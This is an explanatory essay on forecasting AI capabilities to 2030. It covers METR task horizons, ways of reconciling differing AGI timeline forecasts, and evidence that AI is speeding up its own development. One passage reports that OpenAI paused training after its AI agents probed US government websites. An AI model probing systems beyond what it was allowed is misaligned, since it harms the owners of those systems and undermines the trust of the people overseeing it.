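# Forecasting AI five years ahead: why predictions differ so widely, and how to weigh possible futures that are not equally likely

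## What a scenario, a forecast and a probability distribution each claim

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date. Published predictions for the years around 2030 range from systems not much better than those of 2025 to systems that outperform humans at almost every intellectual task.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They add that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". More than 100 experts advised on the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

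A report that calls several futures for AI in 2030 plausible claims little more than that each has a probability above zero. The claim would hold if AI systems in December 2030 were about as capable as they were when the report came out, and it would also hold if they outperformed people at all desk work. Almost nothing that could happen by 2030 would show it to be false. Anyone certain of a plateau or a takeoff would have to reject it, but it is weaker than many readers will take it to be, and it gives little help to a reader who has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each future.

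In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues also cite probability estimates from a pilot study. Researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalist forecasters. Both groups could agree with the sentence about plausible futures, even though the experts' median probability for a sudden speed-up was two and a half times the superforecasters'.

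### Possible, plausible and probable

Words like "could" and "plausible" can carry any of four claims about an outcome:

- It is logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction.
- It is consistent with present evidence, meaning that nothing anyone knows excludes it.
- It is probable, meaning that it is more likely to happen than not.
- It is the most probable outcome, meaning that no rival is likelier.

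If someone rolls four dice behind a screen, all 21 totals from 4 to 24 are consistent with the evidence until somebody looks, but they are far from equally likely. Of the 1,296 ways the dice can fall, one gives a total of 4 and 146 give a total of 14. A total of 14 (11.3%) is therefore 146 times as likely as a total of 4 (0.08%).

Now a bystander glimpses one die and reports that it shows a 1. Four dice can total 22, but that total no longer fits the evidence. Before the glimpse, 14 was the most probable total, but it was still unlikely, and anyone who bet on it would have lost about eight times in nine.

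An outcome with a probability above one half must also be the most probable one, fit the evidence and be possible, but an outcome can meet any of those three conditions and still have a probability below one half. In writing about the future of AI, "plausible" usually means little more than that an outcome fits the evidence and that there is a believable story of how it could come about. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in roughly that way for its four scenarios, which were written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and which the safety report reprints in summary.

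The phrase "consistent with" needs the same care. Bengio and colleagues write that current trends are "consistent with continued improvement", but those trends are also consistent with improvement that stops in 2028. The historical parallel for the stalling scenario is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. An engineer in 1955 with a perfect chart of aircraft speeds had evidence that fitted both continued growth and a plateau. Evidence favours growth only if we would see it more often when growth is about to continue than when it is about to stop. How much more often is a question about probabilities.

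### Outcomes, scenarios and distributions

An *outcome* is one possible result, stated clearly enough that people could later tell whether it happened. A *scenario* is an internally consistent account of how a future could come about, and it usually contains more detail than a single outcome. The stalling scenario, for instance, describes AI systems in 2030 that quickly but unreliably do tasks that would take people hours. It also gives reasons for the stall, including diminishing returns from larger training runs, a drop in investment and a lack of new algorithms. Such detail helps planners picture the situation, but it also makes the scenario less likely to come true as written, because progress could stall for some other reason.

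A scenario claims that something could happen in a certain way, while a forecast claims that something will happen, with or without a stated probability.

To assign probabilities to all possible outcomes, a forecaster needs a *partition*, which divides them into classes that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Nobody can think of every outcome, so most partitions need a *catch-all class* for those the forecaster did not name. A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to each class, or to each range of a quantity, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

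Suppose a family asks a builder how long a new kitchen will take, and the builder, an unusual one, answers with a distribution:

| Months until the kitchen is finished | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% | 35% |
| 4 | 14% | 49% |
| 5 | 11% | 60% |
| 6 | 10% | 70% |
| 7 | 8% | 78% |
| 8 | 7% | 85% |
| 9 | 5% | 90% |
| 10 or more, or any other ending | 10% | 100% |

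The *mode*, the single most probable value, is 3 months. The *median*, which splits the probability into two halves, is 5 months, because the running total passes 50% in that row. The *80% interval*, which leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 9 months. The family should allow a one-in-five chance that the true value falls outside it.

The mode and median differ because the distribution is skewed. A kitchen renovation can't take less than zero time, but it can overrun by a year. A builder who says "most likely three months" can be right and still have a 65% chance of finishing later than that. Readers make a similar mistake when they treat an account of the most likely course of AI as the middle of the forecaster's expectations.

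A builder who writes down the whole table takes a position on every row, including the rows nobody has a story for. This commits the builder to much more than a scenario would and leaves far more open to correction.

### Probability for something that happens once

With dice, a probability can mean a frequency, since a six turns up about one time in six over thousands of throws. The year 2030 will happen only once, so probability in forecasting usually means a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something given what they know.

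Bets give such a probability a definite meaning. Someone who puts the chance of a sudden speed-up in AI at 20% should be equally willing to buy or sell a $20 ticket that pays $100 if the speed-up happens. At 8%, the fair price is $8. An expert and a superforecaster from the pilot study could trade the ticket at $14, and each would expect to profit.

We can also use bets to show why the probabilities over a partition have to add up to 100%. A forecaster might find each of four futures fairly convincing and give each a 30% probability, while agreeing that exactly one of them must occur. She would then consider $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if a given future occurs. If she bought all four tickets, she would pay $120 and get back $100, losing $20 whichever future occurred. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

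Once the outcome is known, a *scoring rule* can grade the forecast. The commonly used Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the speed-up happens, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 8% scores 0.85. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.006. A single result is weak evidence of which forecast was better, since events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen. Results from many questions can show whether a forecaster has good *calibration*, for example whether about a fifth of the events she gave a 20% chance occurred. Neither method can grade a statement that a future is plausible, because it gives no probability.

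The betting argument rules out only inconsistent probabilities, so a person's probabilities can add up perfectly and still be foolish. Judging whether they are reasonable takes evidence. Some analysts hold that for questions like AI in 2030, no single probability distribution is trustworthy, a situation known as deep uncertainty.

### The task horizon

"Progress stalls" is hard to bet on until someone specifies what would stall. One widely used measure is the *task horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The paper is from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems.

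They began with 170 tasks, most of them in software, which take people anything from one second to 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia about a minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. At the long end, one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals worked through most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. To each system's results the researchers fitted a curve:

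*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *p* is the system's chance of completing it, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The data determine β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the horizon. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%.

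Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon at any success rate *q* as the time humans take on tasks that a system solves with probability *q*. They give the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, whose 50% horizon is about 4 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on a task that takes a software engineer 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

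The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts its estimates, notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% also doesn't mean that a system has an even chance of completing every task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completes about a third, always fails about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

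The people whose times set the human baseline were also new to the tasks, as a new hire would be. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The horizon can be quite different outside software. One of the paper's main authors, in a note on its limits for METR (2026), estimates that the horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a newsletter essay, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

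Even on its own tasks, the measure is less precise for the most capable models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ends. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

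Still, the horizon has a familiar unit and a record that starts with systems from 2019. Over the first six years, its *doubling time*, the time it takes to double, was about seven months. A forecaster can also state an outcome in one sentence, such as "At the end of 2030 the best AI system has a 50% task horizon of more than one working month on software tasks." The possible horizons at that date lie on a single scale, so a forecaster can divide them into ranges and give each range a probability. The top range has to stay open-ended and may be the hardest to judge. The METR note says there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean replacing a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone, because no task in the set involves going back and forth with a human.

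The choice of 2030 is largely a convention. The safety report, the OECD paper, *AI Scenarios 2030* from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), and the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) all use it. Sharing a date at least removes one reason for forecasts to differ. There is also a technical reason for choosing 2030. Bengio and colleagues judge that computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency, the main inputs to AI progress, can keep growing exponentially until around then, and that the course of AI becomes even harder to forecast afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, when the end of 2030 was a little over five years away, but as of October 2026 it is a little over four years away.

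## Checking whether two forecasts answer the same question

Two forecasts for the same date can be about different things. One forecaster may mean software that replaces programmers, while another means machines that can do every job. One may give the year she thinks most likely, while another gives the year by which he thinks there is a 50% chance. Readers need to know how much of the gap between two forecasts comes from such differences before they ask who is right.

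Most of the forecasts below concern some version of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates forecast by the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports how the panel divided its probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revises his dates every few months, as in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

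Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, contains his distribution and a fuller one by Kokotajlo. Ord also quotes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. AI Impacts is a research project that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. Metaculus is a website where users earn points for accurate forecasts. Its two dates come from the site's list of AGI questions in July 2026.

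| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Date made | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, on AGI | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | It happens before 2100, which the median expert gives 80% | April to May 2026 | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
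| The same panel, on the pace of progress | An expert panel picks slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for AI at the end of 2030 | — | February to March 2026 | Expert medians: slow 24%, moderate 50%, rapid 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, on coding | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | — | Early 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
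| Daniel Kokotajlo, on all cognitive work | An AI system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | — | Early 2026 | Peak 2028, median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus users, easier question | One AI system passes the SAT, interprets ambiguous sentences, plays video games and passes a Turing test | — | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, harder question | One AI system answers expert questions on any subject, passes programming interviews, assembles a model and passes a Turing test | — | July 2026 | October 2032 |
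| AI Impacts survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | — | 2023 | Median 2047 |
| Dario Amodei | AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | — | January 2025 | "Most likely" 2026 to 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | AI fully automates remote work | — | Around 2025 | Median 2045 |
| Toby Ord | AI doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, and could take over the world if its goals were bad | — | Early 2026 | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |

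A dash means that the number comes without a condition beside it. The forecaster may still have had one in mind.

The dates run from 2026 to 2050, and a reader could easily take that for a 24-year disagreement about AI. Some of it is.

### Different definitions

As Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers in 2016 when machines would reach human level, and worded the question in two ways. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061. When researchers were asked, at the end of a list of occupations, when machines could do all of them, the median was 2138.

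The two forecasts come from one survey, but they are 77 years apart and in the wrong order. An occupation is a set of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than machines that can do every task. Differing views about AI cannot explain the gap. As Alexander suggests, most of the researchers had probably never thought the matter through, and small changes in wording can change such answers a lot.

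Other gaps reflect real differences between the events. Metaculus users expect AI to pass the harder of their two tests about four years after the easier one, although people call both general AI. Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing programmers is mid-2028, and his median for AI matching top experts at nearly everything is 2030. He was revising his numbers that spring and moved the programming date earlier, from late 2029, so the two medians may come from different months.

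A definition can change even within one publication. The main text of the institute's post on AGI requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes the same question as requiring a system to exceed *top* human performance on most non-physical work. Someone who copied the footnote's definition would pair the panel's date with a harder test than the one in the main text.

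Forecasts of the task horizon can also appear to disagree because they use different success rates. The median expert on the panel gives even odds that by 2030 an AI system will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Superforecasters say 2028. Other forecasters use the 50% horizon, the length of task that AI completes with 50% success. At the four-to-six-fold ratio that Kwa and colleagues found, eight hours at 80% corresponds to 32 to 48 hours at 50%. The same forecast could therefore be reported as experts expecting AI to manage either a day's work or a week's work by 2030.

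Then there is the matter of who decides whether the event has happened. An early version of the white paper on the panel, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put the average expert's chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23%. The researchers had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI. A blogger, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through why this matters. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to see it mistakenly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Asked how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", she should answer 36%:

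0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

A forecast of the *share* of panelists who would choose "rapid" is different again, because it averages that share across each possible outcome. The institute corrected its wording, but at least one superforecaster had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did. So the panel's answers on slow, moderate and rapid progress are weaker evidence about 2030 than they look.

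The three labels can also mislead. In the "slow" scenario that Karger and colleagues used, AI can handle half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can unload dishwashers in some homes. One commenter on titotal's post put the chance of AI reaching even these abilities by 2030 below one in a thousand. On the panel, that commenter would have had to choose "slow", the same answer as someone who expects the slow scenario to come true in full.

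Some analysts try to avoid this problem by applying a single definition to everyone's forecasts. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, did so for several well-known forecasters, using the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Its analyst admits that this definition is a bit of a stretch for some of them. Readers can't tell from the resulting chart how many years of difference the shared definition hides.

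### Different parts of one distribution

Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will match top experts peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

As with the kitchen renovation, a long tail of late dates makes the median later than the most likely date. Ord assigns 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after, and 24% to all later terms.

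Four journalists could read this one distribution and write four different stories:

- The most likely year is 2028.
- There is an even chance by 2030.
- It probably won't happen before 2029.
- There is a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 25 years.

All four would be accurate. Ord thinks much of the apparent disagreement about AI comes from people describing different parts of distributions like this one. People who worry about catastrophe talk about the next few years, because even a modest chance of something so important matters. More conservative people say 10 to 20 years is more likely than two or three. Ord agrees with both, and his own distribution has a median of 2038 but about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in the next five years.

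*AI 2027* is the best-known example of this confusion. Many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's dates had slipped a little later by the time they were writing it, so 2027 illustrated how things might go if AI came early.

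Comparing the same statistic from each forecast can also reveal a disagreement that the most likely dates hide. Amodei's "most likely" 2026 to 2027 is only a year or two earlier than Kokotajlo's most likely year. But in February 2025 Amodei added that AI resembling a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030", while Kokotajlo gives only even odds of arrival by then. If they have roughly the same kind of system in mind, they disagree far more about the chance of arrival by 2030 than about the most likely date.

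A group's forecast can differ depending on whether it is reported as an average or a median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study by Karger and colleagues, reports that economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14% on average. The median was 10%, and a minority who gave much higher numbers pulled the average up.

A list of medians also leaves out how unsure each forecaster is. Murphy and colleagues found that only about half the variation in their experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. In 2023 Kokotajlo and Erdil both forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and each has since moved towards the other's view.

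### Different conditions

Some forecasters estimate how soon an AI system *could* exist if developers worked as fast as technically feasible and governments passed no new rules. Others estimate when it *will* exist, allowing for delays. The first kind of estimate usually gives earlier dates.

As a rough calculation, suppose someone adopts Kokotajlo's figures, 27% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2030, as estimates of what is possible at full speed. She also thinks there is an even chance that pauses and regulation will add two years. If they do, the chance by the end of 2030 drops to 27%. Her overall forecast for that date is the average of 27% and 50%, or about 39%, which is about 11 points below her full-speed estimate even though her view of the technology hasn't changed.

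In September 2026, the Associated Press reported one such delay, in which OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its AI agents probed US government websites. A few months earlier, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on first release because Anthropic had already released the models.

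How much a restriction would delay a forecast event depends on how the event is defined. The panel's AGI has to be commercially available, so a ban on releasing it would postpone the date. Kokotajlo's event requires only that the system exist, so a model that a company never releases could count. A pause in training would delay both.

People also tend to drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress was rapid. Without that condition, the figure was 2.5%. Writing that economists expect 3.5% growth from AI omits the condition of rapid progress, to which those economists gave a 14% chance on average.

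### Different people, with different reasons to answer

Karger and colleagues asked one group of economists about rapid progress and compared their answers with those of economists on the institute's standing panel. The median forecast was 10% in the first group and 20% in the second. Among AI experts, the medians were 15% and 23%. The researchers suggest that the results may differ because the groups contained different people and the surveys ran at different times. The first survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, while the panel answered between 9 February and 2 March 2026.

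Two forecasts made a few months apart may differ partly because the later forecaster had seen a model that the earlier one hadn't. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved by more than a year between two updates three months apart, though the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the group's dates only slightly.

How a survey recruits its forecasters also matters. For their own survey, Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 121. Participants agreed to spend about eight hours on the questions at $100 an hour, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location barely changed the results, but the researchers could not adjust for the possibility that people interested in AI were more likely to take part.

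*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of AI but don't define AGI clearly. They also raise billions of dollars from investors who want to hear that AGI is close. Superforecasters have proven records, but mostly on near-term events, and the review warns that their skill may not carry over to long-range questions about something radically new. The members of Samotsvety, one forecasting group in the review, were selected partly for their interest in AI.

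Forecasters also have different incentives. Metaculus scores its users once a question resolves. In 2026, Karger and colleagues couldn't yet pay for accuracy about 2030, so they offered prizes for the most insightful written reasons. Nobody scores an executive in a comparable way, though his reputation may suffer if the date passes without his prediction coming true. These differences give a reader reason to expect some groups to lean toward earlier or later dates, even before looking at their arguments, though they don't make a forecast wrong.

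### Putting two forecasts on a common footing

Five steps deal with most of these problems:

1. Write each forecast as a full sentence, with the event, the condition, the statistic and the date the forecaster made it.
2. Remove any condition that only one of the forecasts has, or apply it to both.
3. Choose one date and find the probability each forecaster gives by then.
4. Compare the definitions. Decide which event should come first, and estimate the delay between them.
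5. Allow for what the later forecaster knew and for how each sample came about. Treat whatever gap remains as disagreement about the world.

Take the panel's median of 2050 for AGI and Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts. They look 20 years apart.

The panel's date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. On that condition, the experts give a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 removes the condition:

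| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the comparable median is roughly 2057. This widens the gap between the two forecasts from 20 years to about 27. The product of two median answers isn't exactly any one expert's view, but it is close enough here.

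The two forecasts can next be compared at a single date, 2039. The experts give the event a 20% chance by then. Kokotajlo's figures for the current presidential term and the next two add up to 76%, and the last of those terms ends in January 2037, so he gives the event at least a 76% chance by 2039.

Each definition is stricter than the other in some way. Kokotajlo's system has to equal top experts, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional. The panel's has to be on sale at a limited price, and most panelists have to agree that it qualifies. Meeting those extra conditions might take a few years, which is too little to explain the gap between the forecasts. Kokotajlo's probability passes 20% during 2028, and the panel's reaches it in 2039, 11 years later. His passes 60% by January 2033, and the panel's does so in 2065, about 32 years later.

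Both forecasts date from the first half of 2026, so new information can't explain much of the gap either. One comes from a single forecaster known for short timelines and the other is the middle of a large group's forecasts, but that only affects whose views we are comparing. Most of the gap is a real disagreement about how quickly AI will improve.

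## Finding what forecasters disagree about

Forecasters disagree about the speed of AI progress partly because they extrapolate from different parts of the historical record. They also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development, whether developers will run short of something they need, and how quickly people will use AI's new abilities.

### How a small difference compounds

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, 58 months before the end of 2030. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found, the horizon would double 8.3 more times by then and reach about 3,700 hours, just under two years of full-time work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a recent doubling time of roughly four months, which would mean 14.5 doublings and a horizon of about 280,000 hours, or 140 years of work. The second forecast is 74 times the first, and a person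 could arrive at either without any theory of how AI works, just by choosing which years' trend to extend.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of test tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the new tasks, compared with 109 days on the old ones. Extrapolated to the end of 2030, that difference alone changes the predicted horizon by a factor of 12.

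| Doubling time | Doublings in 58 months | Horizon at the end of 2030 | Working time, at 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 19.8 | 11 million hours | 5,600 years |
| 109 days | 16.2 | 900,000 hours | 450 years |
| 4 months | 14.5 | 280,000 hours | 140 years |
| 7 months | 8.3 | 3,700 hours | just under 2 years |
| 12 months | 4.8 | 340 hours | 2 months |

The bottom row is a hypothetical slowdown. The top rows are hard to interpret because METR counts something as one long task only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, still count as one-hour tasks. A person works about 80,000 hours in a career, so a 280,000-hour task would take one person about three and a half careers, and it isn't clear how many such tasks exist.

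There are good reasons to prefer either rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. On this view, the seven-month figure is out of date because it averages in the years before reasoning models existed.

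Others suspect that part of the gain was a one-off. Companies build reasoning models with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. They could increase spending on this training quickly while it was a small share of their budgets, but once it is a large share, that spending can grow only about as fast as the budgets. If the four-month rate lasted until the end of 2027 and the seven-month rate then returned, the horizon at the end of 2030 would be about 19,000 hours, or nearly ten working years.

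### Where the measurements run out

Forecasters don't even have a firm starting point. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these estimates from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
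| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose by four minutes, so people who follow different horizons would report very different amounts of progress. But METR finds that the two horizons show very similar trends over longer periods, and the intervals are too wide to conclude much from comparing two models.

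For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end of the 50% interval is 11 times the lower end, or about 3.5 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 14 months of progress. Two forecasters who agree about the future can therefore still differ by more than a year of progress on how capable the model is now.

In May 2026, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours, along with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For a model that strong, a few results on the longest tasks determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. To get a better estimate, METR would need many longer tasks and would have to find skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

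A plateau is hard to detect in advance for a different reason. Growth that will level off can look exponential at first, as aircraft speeds did in 1955. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which climbs faster and faster towards a fixed date, but that fit doesn't rule out a later plateau. Fitting a logistic curve to the early part alone can give a very different ceiling after a small change in the data. So anyone who expects progress to stall by 2030 has to argue from something other than the horizons measured so far.

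### AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasts above are based on a fixed doubling time. Many forecasters expect it to change, because AI systems now help build their successors.

Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the endless series adds up to a finite time:

4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

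If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon mathematically becomes infinite in June 2029. About 13 doublings fit into the first 30 months and nearly nine more into the next six. No real quantity keeps growing like that, so something would have to interrupt the growth. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the last, only about nine fit into the full 58 months, and the horizon is somewhere above 6,000 hours at the end of 2030.

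These futures look much the same at first, so people who disagree completely about 2030 can agree about next year. After one year, the horizon would have doubled 3.4 times in the accelerating case, 3 times with a fixed doubling time and 2.8 times in the slowing case. The horizons would be about 125, 96 and 81 hours, far closer together than the two ends of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

Better AI speeds up research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling may take more research than the last. Doubling times shrink if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty and lengthen otherwise.

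Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists model this race in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a note about the paper for METR (2026), Cunningham and a co-author say the most uncertain link is how much an increase in AI's capabilities speeds up improvements in algorithms. They say an acceleration could fizzle out because developers run short of data or computing power, or because AI becomes very good at research without improving as much at other things. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their numerical estimates a loose first draft.

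Cunningham and his co-author avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean different things by it. Some apply it to any feedback from AI's abilities to its development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that develops its successor without people. People who disagree about whether it has begun may therefore agree on the facts.

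#### The evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, but a company can automate most of its coding without developing AI five times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.2. The overall gain is smaller because engineers do only part of the research work, and research also needs computing power for experiments. Better algorithms, moreover, account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

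*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 essay by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, makes the most detailed case that the feedback is weak. Naam estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Their 80% horizon on research tasks was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the period as a whole. The trend in benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model at the time. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ but doubts that this could explain a 16-fold gap.

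He also cites an Anthropic chart in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks and completes none entirely alone.

In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, conducted with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's own index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

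The index was more informative than informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports six months earlier, METR (2026) had found similar faults in a staff survey, including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

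METR's result also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, explains that METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

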